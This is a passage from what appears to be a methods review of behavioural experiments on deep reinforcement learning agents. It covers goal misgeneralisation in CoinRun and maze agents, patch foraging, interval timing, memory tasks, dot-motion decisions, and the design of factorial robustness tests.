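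*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtained the same result in small mazes without dead ends. It also notes that an agent acting at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out. Reaching an object is therefore weak evidence of a preference, and experimenters should compare the agent's choices with those of a randomly moving agent.

Brown and Young (2026) tested preferences on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of many of these agents on a different object. They then tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

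To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object $i$ a score $s_i$ and modelled the choice between $A$ and $B$ as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

This is a logistic psychometric function with the difference in score as the stimulus level. It implies that an agent that chooses $A$ over $B$ 73% of the time and $B$ over $C$ 73% of the time should choose $A$ over $C$ 88% of the time. For 108 agents, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, since these agents had only seen one object at a time.

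Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour did, the opposite of the result with the yellow line. But the influence also depended on the particular colour or shape. A cross had the strongest influence of all the features and black had the weakest, so a single pair of objects can't show whether agents generally rely more on colour or on shape. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, but with so many combinations, one odd training run is unlikely to have produced the overall pattern.

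Agents that had learned to seek one object and were then trained to seek another still tended to choose objects with features of the first. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent relied on it more and learned less about the second goal's new feature. An experimenter who knows only the final training task could therefore misinterpret a preference that came from an earlier one.

### How value estimates respond to the reward

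If a CoinRun agent's critic responded to the coin itself, adding a coin to an image should raise the value estimate $V$. Langosco and colleagues compared value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic gave its highest value just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it. This shows that the policy wasn't heading for the wall, and that the actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. They could differ because the critic doesn't choose the agent's actions during a test.

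In an earlier CoinRun study, *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a PPO agent for about two billion steps. The only reward was a fixed bonus for the coin, so they could read $V$ as the discounted probability of completing the level. They looked for moments when this estimate was badly wrong. In one frame it rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching player for a buzzsaw.

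With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, a rise from 95% to 98% equals the effect of being about 31 steps closer to a certain reward, which is a modest response. The false coin also happened to appear next to a wall, where real coins appear. The critic may respond to a coin and a wall together but not to a coin in the open, which would help reconcile the two studies, although they also used different versions of the game and different networks. The false coin and the false buzzsaw came from ordinary play, so other things in the picture were changing too. An experimenter could test the wall's effect by painting coins into the same frames at various distances from a wall.

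Hilton and colleagues ran a controlled test for the buzzsaws by editing the network's weights to remove a feature that detected them. The share of levels the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. The unedited agent failed 32.2% of levels because of buzzsaws when they were made invisible, so the edited network could still detect many of them in some other way. The same edit for coins would show whether a CoinRun agent needs to see the coin.

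Coins in CoinRun are always worth the same, but the value of food and water in Crafter depends on the player's condition. Naderi and colleagues measured how much $V$ rose when they added water to the scene, at different levels of health and thirst. If the critic responded only to the sight of water, the rise would be about the same each time. In 82% of cases, the rise was positive and larger for a player with low health and no water left than for players who were healthier, less thirsty or both. The figure for food was 83%. Random values would produce this result only about a quarter of the time. Iron, which the player can collect only with a stone pickaxe, showed a similar pattern. In 88% of cases, $V$ was highest when both the iron and the pickaxe were present.

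### When to leave a shrinking reward

Experimenters can also vary in steps how large a reward is and how hard it is to get. Biologists study this with patch foraging, in which an animal feeding in a patch that gradually runs out has to decide when to travel to a fresh one. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) gave this problem to 12 actor-critic agents, each with an LSTM. The agents moved around a flat 3D world with two patches and detected objects with simulated laser rays instead of pixels.

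An agent that has spent $n$ steps in a patch receives

$$r(n) = N_0 e^{-\lambda n}$$

on its next step there, with $N_0 = 1/30$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. The reward therefore halves about every 69 steps. Entering one patch restores the other to its full reward. The experimenters varied the distance between patches, which determines how long the agent must go without reward when it leaves.

The marginal value theorem gives the best time to leave, which is when the current reward falls to the average reward per step for the whole cycle of feeding and travelling. If each trip takes $\tau$ steps, and we treat steps as continuous, the best $n$ satisfies

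$$N_0 e^{-\lambda n} = \frac{N_0\,(1-e^{-\lambda n})}{\lambda\,(n+\tau)}.$$

A forager should stay longer in a patch when the next one is farther away, because a longer trip lowers the average reward it could get by leaving. The best stay is about 86 steps when the trip takes 50 steps, and about 115 when it takes 100.

The agents did stay longer when the distance was greater. They trained with distances between 5 and 12 metres, and at test distances of 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres, their stay grew by 9.6 steps per metre, with a standard error of 0.9. On average, they stayed 15.8 steps longer than the theorem's optimal time. However, the study calculated that time from the average reward each agent earned. An agent that forages inefficiently earns less on average, so its calculated optimal time is later and it looks closer to optimal than it is.

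Discounting explains much of the excess, because it makes the larger but later rewards of a fresh patch count for less. When Wispinski and colleagues accounted for each agent's discount factor, the average excess fell to 0.9 steps, which is not significantly different from zero. But errors in opposite directions offset each other in this average. The agents stayed too long at 6 and 8 metres and left too early at 12, so they responded to distance less strongly than they should have.

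The study doesn't show which signal made the agents leave. The patch darkened from white to black in exact proportion to its reward, and both changed with the time spent inside. An agent could respond to the colour, the reward it had just received (which was also part of its input) or an internal count of steps. These signals are as closely linked as the floor and the pill in the T-shaped maze. An experimenter could separate colour from reward by keeping the patch white while its reward shrinks.

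Recordings from inside one agent bear on this question but don't settle it. The activity of some LSTM units rose during a visit to a patch, and rose faster on visits that ended early, as neural activity does in monkeys performing a similar task. When the patches were farther apart, the activity rose further before the agent left. The links were weak, with a correlation of −0.12 between the speed of the rise and the time of leaving for one unit at one step. The unit's activity may also accompany the decision to leave without causing it.

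### A goal or a learned response?

Researchers often describe these agents as having a goal, such as reaching the end of a level. A more cautious description is that they have learned responses to certain sights, such as moving right and jumping when an obstacle is near. Both descriptions fit an agent that runs past a coin.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to choose between them. They compare how well two families of explanation predict the agent's path $\tau$. In one, the agent pursues some reward function $R$. In the other, it is a "device" $d$, a fixed rule that maps observations to actions:

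$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward function or device is in advance. If an agent earns little reward at test but the goal-based family predicts its path better, its behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation.

The researchers tried this in a 20 × 20 grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a probability above 0.999 of coming from a goal-directed agent, while mostly random wandering had a probability of 0.07. However, they generated these paths with simple programs instead of trained networks, and their devices could detect only the type of square directly in front of them. A neural network that receives the whole screen can respond in far more complicated ways, and including such responses among the devices could change these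 probabilities.

The consistent preferences that Brown and Young found also fit both descriptions. An agent that ranks goals would choose consistently, but so would a network in which each colour and shape adds a fixed amount to the tendency to approach. Their model likewise treats an object's value as the sum of its features' values, and it predicts the agents' choices fairly well.

Stronger evidence for a goal comes from changing the internal signal that represents it. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in the maze network that tracked the position of the cheese. When they raised one activation out of 32,768, at a point in one of these channels that corresponded to another place in the maze, the agent often went there instead. This suggests the network contains something like a target that other parts use to choose a route. But the edit failed for some locations and worked less well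 than moving the cheese. The effect of straight-line distance also suggests that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the approach, which fits a description of the behavior as a response better than as pursuit of a goal.

Psychologists test rats for the same distinction by making a reward less valuable. If a rat that has just eaten its fill still presses a lever for food, the pressing is probably a habit. The Crafter experiment with food and water is similar, but it measured only the critic, so it doesn't show whether a thirsty agent is more likely to walk to the water. In the foraging experiment, the agents changed their actions when they had to travel farther. But they had trained on the whole range of test distances, so they could have learned a separate response to each. Longer distances in a larger world would be a harder test.

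A detour can also test whether an agent has a goal or has only learned to move in one direction. If the only way to the right-hand end of a CoinRun level began with a long walk to the left, an agent with the goal of reaching the end should take it, while an agent that had learned to move right should get stuck. The cheese mazes already contain many such detours, and the agent still reaches the upper right corner in mazes it has never seen. The evidence for a goal is therefore stronger for the maze agent than for the CoinRun agent, even though both ignored the object they had been rewarded for reaching.

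## How does the agent respond to the timing of stimuli?

The foraging agents may have decided when to leave a patch by how long they had been there or by its fading colour, which gave them the same information. Testing whether an agent can measure time requires removing such clues, so that elapsed time is the only guide to the right action.

Timing experiments vary how long an interval the agent must measure, how long it must wait between a cue and the action that depends on it, or how long it can watch a noisy stimulus before answering. These test different abilities. For example, an agent can remember for 80 steps that a cue meant "left" but be unable to tell 80 steps from 20. An agent that can count steps may still answer after a single glimpse when it would do better to keep watching.

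### Copying an interval

*Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019) used Psychlab to test whether agents can copy an interval. The agent looks at a central cross, and a target appears elsewhere on the monitor. A red cue flashes, followed later by a yellow one. The agent must then wait for as long as the time between the cues before it turns to the target. The interval varied from 10 to 100 frames in steps of 10 (167 to 1,667 milliseconds at 60 frames per second).

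If $t_s$ is the interval between the cues and $t_p$ is the agent's wait, the agent usually earned a reward when

$$|t_p - t_s| < 8k.$$

The factor $k$ started each episode at 2.5 and dropped to 1.5 once the agent had earned two rewards for that interval, which reduced the tolerance from 20 frames to 12. An agent that always waited 55 frames would meet the stricter tolerance only for intervals of 50 and 60 frames, a fifth of the trials, so the agent has to adjust its wait to the interval to succeed.

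A recurrent agent with an LSTM learned to reproduce time intervals almost perfectly, including intervals it had not been trained on, some of them outside the training range. More surprisingly, a feed-forward agent with no memory also learned the task, but more slowly and less accurately. Its waits varied more, it did worse on untrained intervals, and it waited too long after the shortest intervals and not long enough after the longest.

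The feed-forward agent kept time by moving its gaze. After the red cue, its gaze followed much the same path in every trial, so its position when the yellow cue flashed depended on the length of the interval between the cues. It then turned onto a second path toward the target, which took longer to complete after a longer interval. The network didn't need to remember anything because its current view always showed how far along it was. Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", after "stigmergy", in which animals pass information to each other through their surroundings. The recurrent agent kept its gaze near the centre and moved to the target at the right time. The main pattern of activity in its LSTM rose between the cues, then fell back to its starting level over an equal time.

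These recordings are good evidence for two different mechanisms, and an intervention could test this. If an experimenter moved the feed-forward agent's gaze to a later point on its path, the agent should behave as if more time had passed. Moving the recurrent agent's gaze in the same way should have little effect on how long it waits.

The feed-forward agent's errors resemble those of people and monkeys, whose copies of an interval also drift toward the average. A common explanation is that an observer with a noisy sense of time does well to combine each measurement with what it knows about typical intervals. In the simplest version, with normal distributions, the best estimate is

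$$t_e = w\,t_m + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_m^2},$$

where $t_m$ is the measurement, $\sigma_m^2$ its error variance, and $\mu$ and $\sigma_0^2$ the mean and variance of the intervals in the experiment. The noisier the measurement, the closer the estimate lies to $\mu$. A more detailed model of this kind fitted the agent's data fairly well. However, Deverett and colleagues note that the parameters of such models are hard to pin down, and a gaze path that doesn't stretch or shrink far enough would produce the same errors without any such estimate.

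They also found that an LSTM with fixed random weights worked as well as a trained one. A recurrent network's activity changes over time even if it hasn't been trained to keep time, and the layers around it can apparently learn to use those changes as a clock.

Agents may also keep time without a counter. Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, trained LSTM agents to mark a fixed interval of two to five steps repeatedly while watching a video. The agents also kept time on new videos and on a blank one, so their timing didn't depend on the pictures. Their LSTM activity oscillated with the same period as the interval. This is weaker evidence of a mechanism than it seems, because the same activity produces the agent's actions, and an agent that acts every fourth step will have some activity that repeats every four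 steps however it keeps time. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, found units that fire at particular moments and others whose activity rises or falls steadily. Neuroscientists have seen both kinds of activity in brains.

### When does the agent check the oven?

In Chronocooked's fixed-interval task, the agent puts an onion in an oven, waits for an invisible timer to run out, and delivers the soup for a reward of 1. Constant checking works as well as keeping time, so Pednekar and colleagues measure the first oven check instead of relying on the success rate. This is the timer's reading when the agent begins the unbroken series of checks that ends with it taking the soup. If the soup takes 12 steps and the agent checks at steps 3, 10, 11 and 12, the first oven check is 10, because the check at step 3 was not part of the final series.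 A value of 0 means the agent checked continuously from the start.

An agent could still get a value near 12 by walking a fixed route that takes 12 steps, much like the feed-forward agent's gaze path. The researchers therefore counted how many different action sequences each agent used while waiting. A single sequence suggests that the agent times the wait by its movements, while many suggest that it keeps time internally. This measure is less conclusive than the first oven check because an agent could have a separate routine for each starting position.

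The study compared three types of PPO agent: one with a convolutional network (CNN) and no memory, one with an LSTM, and one with a continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN), a simpler design meant to be closer to biology. The recurrent networks had 8, 125 or 256 memory units. Each agent learned a single cooking time between 4 and 24 steps, with four training runs per condition.

Agents without memory checked the oven almost continuously. Agents with 125 or 256 memory units waited, and they waited longer when the soup took longer, usually using many different action sequences. The reward didn't favour waiting, so they probably did this because PPO often includes a small bonus for varied actions, which encourages an agent to wander when its actions make no difference. In an earlier version of the task, such a bonus made agents move around the grid while the soup cooked. But wandering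 alone doesn't explain why agents come back at about the right time.

People's timing errors typically grow in proportion to the interval. If the standard deviation of their responses is 1 second for a 10-second interval, it should be about 2 seconds for a 20-second one, so the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean stays constant. For this pattern to hold fully, the mean response must also increase linearly with the target interval and stay close to it. Some networks met some of these conditions, but none met all of them.

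A second task can also make an agent check the oven later. In *Modulation of temporal decision-making in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Khaluf and colleagues, 2025), one agent only had to cook, while another also had to judge whether numbers were below 5 during the first four steps of cooking. The second agent checked the oven later on average at all four cooking times, which ranged from 7 to 10 steps. People also wait too long when they have a second task.

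However, the number task kept the second agent busy during the period when the first could have checked too early. Removing early checks raises the average even if the agent's timing is unchanged. A fairer comparison would make the first agent stay away from the oven for the same four steps without showing it any numbers. The experiment also had only one trained agent for each combination of task and cooking time, so some of the difference may come from chance variation between training runs.

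### Sorting durations into short and long

In Chronocooked's temporal bisection task, the oven runs for either a short or a long time, such as 4 or 12 steps, and then signals that the soup is ready. The agent earns the reward by taking the soup to one counter after the short time and to another after the long one. After training, the experimenters test it on the durations in between, which have no correct answer, and fit a logistic curve with midpoint $x_0$ and steepness $1/k$ to its choices. The midpoint, called the bisection point, is the duration at which the agent picks each counter half the time. The Weber ratio measures how blurred the boundary is compared with the duration itself:

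$$\text{Weber ratio} = \frac{t_{75}-t_{25}}{x_0} = \frac{2k\ln 3}{x_0},$$

where $t_{25}$ and $t_{75}$ are the durations at which the agent answers "long" 25% and 75% of the time. If $x_0$ is 8 steps and $k$ is 1, the ratio is 0.27.

The table separates agents that never learned to deliver soup from those that delivered it but couldn't sort the durations.

| Network and memory units | Runs that learned to deliver soup | Successful sorting among those runs |
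|---|---|---|
| CNN, no memory | 100% | 8.3% |
| LSTM, 8 | 22.2% | 100% |
| LSTM, 125 | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM, 256 | 100% | 97.9% |
| CTRNN, 8 | 16.7% | 100% |
| CTRNN, 125 | 85.4% | 75.0% |
| CTRNN, 256 | 97.9% | 93.8% |

The two smallest networks have perfect sorting scores, but these scores cover only the few runs that learned to deliver soup at all. Memory clearly matters for sorting, because the CNN always learned to cook but rarely learned to sort. When it did learn to sort, its answers switched abruptly from "short" to "long", while the larger recurrent networks had smooth curves like those of people.

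An average over training runs can be smooth even if each agent switches abruptly, as with an average over starting situations. Pednekar and colleagues took the bisection point from a curve averaged over four runs, so curves for single agents would better show how sharply each one divides the durations.

The agents' bisection point also differed from that of humans. Across 148 human experiments, the bisection point followed the arithmetic mean of the two training durations and was at most about 90% of it. The agents' bisection point stayed closer to the geometric mean, at no more than about 1.2 times its value. With durations of 2 and 32 steps, the arithmetic mean is 17 and the geometric mean is 8, so the agents would start to answer "long" at about 10 steps or earlier, where most people would still answer "short". Psychologists often take a bisection point at the geometric mean as a sign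 that an observer represents time logarithmically, but any internal signal that changes quickly at first and then levels off would also make the bisection point early.

The Weber ratio rose as the two training durations moved further apart, as it does in people, but more steeply. Weber's law predicts that the ratio should stay the same if both durations increase by the same factor. When the long duration was twice the short one, the agents did not depart significantly from this law. When it was three times as long, the CTRNN violated the law. The law is harder to check because durations must be whole numbers of time steps, which leaves only two test durations between 3 and 6 steps. Pednekar and colleagues point out that a non-significant departure doesn't confirm the law. They conclude that the agents can time intervals successfully, but that there is no quantitative evidence that the agents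 do so as people do.

The agents' ability to time stimuli was limited in harder versions of the tasks. They succeeded 79% of the time when they had to sort the cooking times of two ovens that started at different moments, but about 25% of the time with three ovens. They were also worse at timing an oven that started by itself than one they had started.

### Remembering a cue, or standing where it was useful

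An agent can also store a cue in its surroundings. One agent did this in a wide corridor that Déletang and colleagues used, where a grass or sand tile at the start shows which way to turn at the end.

An agent without memory chooses its action from the current observation alone. For the cue to affect its final turn, something in view must differ between grass trials and sand trials at every step in between. The agent can create this difference by walking to the left-hand wall after grass and the right-hand wall after sand. Its position then stores the one bit of information the task requires, and it only has to follow that wall and turn to the same side.

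In ordinary trials, both this agent, which has no memory, and one with an LSTM walked along the correct side more than 98% of the time. Pushing the agents to the opposite wall broke the link between cue and position but did not change the LSTM's contents. Only the agent without memory then failed, reaching the correct end in 11% of grass trials and 0.4% of sand trials. If the push had merely confused it, it should have succeeded about half the time. It nearly always went to the wrong end, which is much stronger evidence that it follows the nearest wall than a drop in performance alone would be.

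The push shows that the other agent doesn't need the information in its position, but it might still use it. This agent also walks along the correct side, so the wall might serve as a backup. An experimenter could test this by erasing the LSTM's contents without moving the agent. If it still reaches the correct end, the wall is enough to guide this agent too.

Other experiments measure how much internal memory the environment can replace. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find a goal in a 13 × 13 grid, with or without a visible path. A simple agent with 16 weights per action and a visible shortest path earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. However, a ready-made shortest path also shows the agent where to go, so it is not only a substitute for memory. Their experiment in which the path forms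 while the agent explores is closer to the floor-memory maze.

An experimenter can prevent the agent from using its position by making the corridor one tile wide. The Endless T-Maze of Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, has no sideways position at all. The agent can only move forward or turn, and each corridor begins with a new cue that replaces the last one. *ALER* (2026) gives success rates for corridors of 2 to 5 steps:

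| Corridors | PPO, no memory | PPO with LSTM | GTrXL | FFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

GTrXL is a transformer that keeps a store of its recent activity, and FFM is a network whose memories fade exponentially. With one corridor, an agent that always reached the junction and then guessed would succeed half the time, so the agent without memory must have had some problem besides its lack of memory.

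Success should fall from one corridor to five even if replacing a cue is no harder than remembering the first one, because the agent has to get every turn right. An agent that succeeds at each turn with probability 0.47 should complete three corridors with probability 0.10 and five with probability 0.02. GTrXL did slightly better than that, so its results don't suggest that replacing a cue is harder. FFM's results do, because at 0.92 per turn it should complete five corridors 66% of the time, but it did so only 3% of the time.

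Experimenters can test the effect of delay alone by lengthening a single corridor. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) did this with networks that learned by copying an expert instead of from reward. Training reliably produced networks that remembered a one-bit cue over corridors of up to 20 steps, but only three to six of the eight training runs succeeded at 40 to 80 steps. This measures how delay affects learning, not how fast a trained network forgets. Measuring forgetting would require freezing a trained agent and testing it on longer delays than it trained on.

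Pong allows a similar test. The experimenter hides the ball for a growing number of frames as it approaches and records whether the agent still hits it. A DQN that uses its last four observations has no direct record of the ball once the ball has been missing from all four. But if the paddle has already reached the right height, the agent only has to keep it there, and the paddle's position shows where the ball will arrive. Moving the paddle away while the ball is hidden would show whether the agent remembers where the ball was going.

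### Watching noisy motion

The dot-motion task tests whether an agent combines evidence over time. Some dots drift left or right together while the rest jump at random, and the observer reports the direction of the drift. Coherence is the proportion of dots that drift together. At low coherence a single glimpse is unreliable, so watching longer helps.

UNREAL, which failed this task at every coherence, also stayed at chance in two other Psychlab tasks. In change detection, it saw two arrays of coloured shapes separated by a delay and had to report whether anything had changed. In object tracking, a few of several identical circles briefly changed colour, then all the circles moved around, and it had to report whether a given circle had changed colour. Leibo and colleagues concluded that UNREAL had considerable difficulty learning to combine information over time, despite its LSTM.

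When an agent scores at chance even on the easiest level, researchers can't estimate a threshold or tell which part of the task is the obstacle. UNREAL received one image at a time, so it needed its memory just to detect that a dot had moved. Deverett and colleagues' recurrent agent later measured intervals of up to 100 frames in the same laboratory, so LSTM agents can learn to use their memory there.

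Wispinski and colleagues gave their agents an easier version of the dot-motion task. The network received the last four frames together and summed each visual feature over the whole image, which suits a task about overall motion. The agent chose "left", "right" or "wait" and didn't have to steer its gaze. Coherence varied from 0% to 100% during training, so there were always some easy trials to learn from. These agents' success therefore doesn't show that UNREAL's type of network was the problem.

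The researchers froze the agents and ran 500 trials for each direction and coherence. The agents answered faster and more accurately when the motion was clearer. They failed to answer in only 0.35% of trials, so missing responses hardly affect the response times. They always took their most probable action, so the smoothness of their logistic accuracy curve came from the random dots.

How long the agents watched depended on the discount factor $\gamma$ that they trained with. If an agent is correct with probability $p_n$ after $n$ samples of motion, answering then is worth $\gamma^n p_n$. Waiting for another sample pays off if

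$$\gamma\,p_{n+1} > p_n.$$

A hand-built program that adds up the motion signal was right 80.3% of the time after one sample, 86.2% after two and 89.1% after three. With these figures, a second sample is worth waiting for if $\gamma$ is above 0.93, and a third if $\gamma$ is above 0.97. The agents could also stop early when the motion was clear, but they too were generally slower and more accurate when $\gamma$ was higher.

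A person can favor speed or accuracy on request. Each of these agents had a fixed $\gamma$, and the comparison was between agents trained differently, so it shows how training affects the balance between speed and accuracy, but not whether a single agent can adjust it.

### Adding up evidence or waiting for a clear view

The recurrent agents averaged 93.3% correct, compared with 80.3% for the hand-built program when it used one sample. Agents without a recurrent layer also beat 80.3%, so the recurrent agents' higher accuracy is not enough to show that they added up several samples. The non-recurrent agents learned the task faster, and their accuracy and response times varied with coherence in much the same way as those of the recurrent agents.

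The 80.3% ceiling applies only to an observer that must answer after one sample, whatever that sample shows. An observer that chooses when to answer can wait for a clear sample, a strategy psychologists call extrema detection. Suppose a fifth of samples are clear and point the right way 95% of the time, while the rest do so 76.6% of the time. The average is 80.3%, but an observer that ignores the unclear samples is right 95% of the time without combining samples.

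The evidence that the recurrent agents added up samples is that activity in about 73% of their LSTM units built up at a rate that depended on coherence. In the agents without recurrence, the activity that Wispinski and colleagues examined changed only on the step just before the answer. An experimenter could also test this from the agent's behavior by adding a short burst of motion early in a trial. If the agent adds up evidence, even a burst too weak to trigger an answer should affect a much later choice, whereas if it waits for a clear sample, the burst should have no effect once it is no longer in the four most recent frames.

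Noise in training also mattered. Recurrent agents trained only on perfectly coherent dots averaged about 80.3% when tested on the noisy ones. One sample of perfect motion is enough, so they had no reason during training to keep watching. The noisy dots were also unfamiliar, so part of the shortfall may be unrelated to how many samples they used.

Another group of agents answered by moving a simulated arm to one of two targets, as 13 people did in a matching experiment. Both the agents and the people sometimes started toward one target and then switched to the other. These switches corrected mistakes more often than they caused them, although the evidence for the agents was only just significant. The critic's value estimate, $V$, just before the arm touched a target rose with coherence, much like people's confidence ratings. At that moment, a correct answer was worth about 1 and a wrong one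 about 0, so $V$ should be close to the predicted chance of being right. But a critic that only tracked coherence would produce the same curve. Comparing $V$ on correct and wrong trials with the same coherence would show whether it tracks the chance of being right or only coherence.

### Why steps are not milliseconds

A response time in game steps has no fixed equivalent in human time. A person who responds in 300 milliseconds takes 18 steps in a game that runs at 60 steps per second, but 9 steps at 30 steps per second. If the game waits for the agent, an agent that needs 12 steps needs 12 at either speed, so it is faster than the person at 60 steps per second and slower at 30. The agents in the dot-motion experiment also had no nerve or muscle delays, which take up part of any human response time.

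Patterns in response times can be compared between people and agents because they don't depend on the speed of the clock. Both people and agents answered more slowly when the dots were less coherent. In visual search, extra items slowed the human observer in some conditions but never slowed UNREAL.

Running an agent's network more often allows finer measurements of its response times, within limits. Some of Wispinski and colleagues' agents acted 60 times per second, once for each new frame of dots. Others acted 180 times per second, so they processed each frame three times. They could respond at more moments but received no extra information about the dots, and their results were similar to those of the slower agents.

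Atari agents usually act only on every fourth frame, and an agent that also sees only those frames can miss a short flash completely. If a flash starts at a random moment, it appears in the agent's input 25% of the time when it lasts one frame, 50% when it lasts two, 75% when it lasts three, and 100% when it lasts four. A plot of detection against duration would then look like a psychometric function with a threshold of about three frames, even for an agent that detects everything it is shown. To avoid this, the experimenter can time each flash to begin on a frame that the agent sees, or record which flashes reached the network.

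If a game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, the agent's response can appear later than it was. To measure how quickly the network responds, the experimenter should record the action it chose rather than the one the game performed.

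## How far can a one-factor result be trusted?

An experimenter who changes one thing at a time can miss a weakness that appears only when two things change together. Suppose an agent has to reach an object, and the experimenter moves the object, adds a distractor, or does both. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Invented example | No distractor | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Object in its usual place | 95% | 92% |
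| Object moved | 93% | 40% |

Testing one change at a time would fill in every cell except the 40%. Moving the object costs the agent 2 percentage points and the distractor costs 3, so the experimenter might expect about 90% with both. The gap between this expectation and the actual result is the interaction:

$$I = Y_{\text{both}} - (Y_{\text{baseline}} + \Delta_{\text{moved}} + \Delta_{\text{distractor}}) = 40 - (95 - 2 - 3) = -50.$$

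An agent that has learned to go to the target's usual place could easily produce this pattern. A distractor elsewhere does it little harm, and if the usual place is empty, it heads for the only object in view. It has to tell the two objects apart only when the target has moved and a distractor is also present, and it may never have learned to do that.

The Amidar agent's trouble with nearby enemies depended on a second factor, since the player usually died quickly only when it also couldn't jump. Tosch and colleagues could detect this because they used a full factorial design, testing every combination of four enemy movement rules, two starting arrangements, and jumping on or off, for 16 conditions.

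### What a factorial design costs

A factorial design gives the average effect of each factor as well as the interactions, but the average can be misleading. In the invented table, moving the object lowers success by 2 points without the distractor and by 52 with it, so the average drop of 27 points is far from both.

Whether a small interaction appears also depends on the scale of measurement. If success is 90% at baseline and 80% under each change alone, adding the losses predicts 70% under both changes, while adding the changes in log-odds predicts 64%. A result of 64% would therefore be an interaction on the percentage scale but not on the log-odds scale. The drop to 40% is an interaction on both scales.

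The number of conditions grows quickly as factors are added. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of prompts for code-writing language models, gives the example of three factors with three levels each, which makes 27 conditions. The paper's formula for a three-way interaction subtracts the three separate effects from the combined result. The remainder also includes any interactions between pairs of factors, so a large value doesn't show that all three factors have to be present.

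Crossing four factors with five levels each gives 625 conditions, compared with 17 when varying one factor at a time. At 200 rollouts per condition, that is 125,000 rollouts instead of 3,400. This is practical for a frozen agent in a fast game. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov and Zelezetsky, 2026) presents a platform game, built for testing visual changes, that runs at up to 33 million steps per second on one graphics processor. At that speed, with 1,000 steps per rollout, simulating the game for all 625 conditions would take about four seconds, plus the time to run the agent's network.

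Experiments that train a new agent for every condition can rarely test every combination of factor levels. They can instead use two levels per factor and run only some of the combinations. With six factors, for example, a well-chosen 32 of the 64 combinations are enough to estimate each factor's separate effect and every interaction between two factors, as long as interactions among four or more factors are negligible.

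### Combined changes in robots

The best recent data on combined changes come from robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), one policy succeeded 82% to 99% of the time under each of four changes alone, but only 12% to 13% of the time under three combinations of them. Multiplying the four separate success rates gives 69%, so independent failures can't explain the drop.

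In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) tested six robot policies from 400 starting situations each. Using the same starts each time, they changed the camera, lighting, robot position, image quality, motor control and wording of the instruction, first separately and then all together, at three levels of severity. At medium severity, one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, passed all six separate tests but failed the combined one in 13.5% of starts. In another 13.75%, it failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. The outcome therefore differed in 27.25% of starts, although the two overall pass rates were only 0.25 percentage points apart.

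They also report that, for the policy VLA-JEPA at the mildest severity, 75% of the combined failures came from starts that had passed every separate test. If combined failures were scattered at random, that figure would be about 88%, because their numbers imply that about that share of all starts had passed every separate test. This policy's actions are also partly random, so some outcomes would have changed on a rerun. The result shows that the separate tests were poor at predicting which starts would fail, but it isn't evidence of an interaction.

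Sawada and Kasahara's design adds one condition to the six separate tests, whereas a full factorial design would need 64 conditions. But if an agent fails when the changes are combined, the design can't show which of the six caused the failure. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) recommends keeping single-factor tests to identify what a policy is sensitive to and how strong each change should be. An experimenter can then use the remaining rollouts to test combinations of the changes that seem most likely to interact.

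### Many trials on one agent

A precise result for one agent can be a poor guide to the next agent trained in the same way. Suppose an experimenter trains $R$ agents and runs $n$ independent rollouts with each. If $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between training runs and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation between rollouts of the same agent, the standard error of the overall mean is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Rn}}.$$

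Running more rollouts per agent reduces only the error from variation within an agent ($\sigma_w$), not the error from variation between agents ($\sigma_b$). If $\sigma_b$ is 10 percentage points and $\sigma_w$ is 50, running 10,000 rollouts on one agent gives a standard error of 10 points. Running 100 rollouts on each of ten agents gives a standard error of 3.5 points with a tenth as many rollouts in total.

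Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, measured both kinds of variation. They trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on five Atari games, then had every agent play 100 games. A2C agents averaged 2,425 points in Q*bert, but this was among the least common scores because each agent's scores fell into two clusters. In Space Invaders, two clusters appeared when the researchers pooled the agents' scores, which suggests that some training runs produced better players than others.

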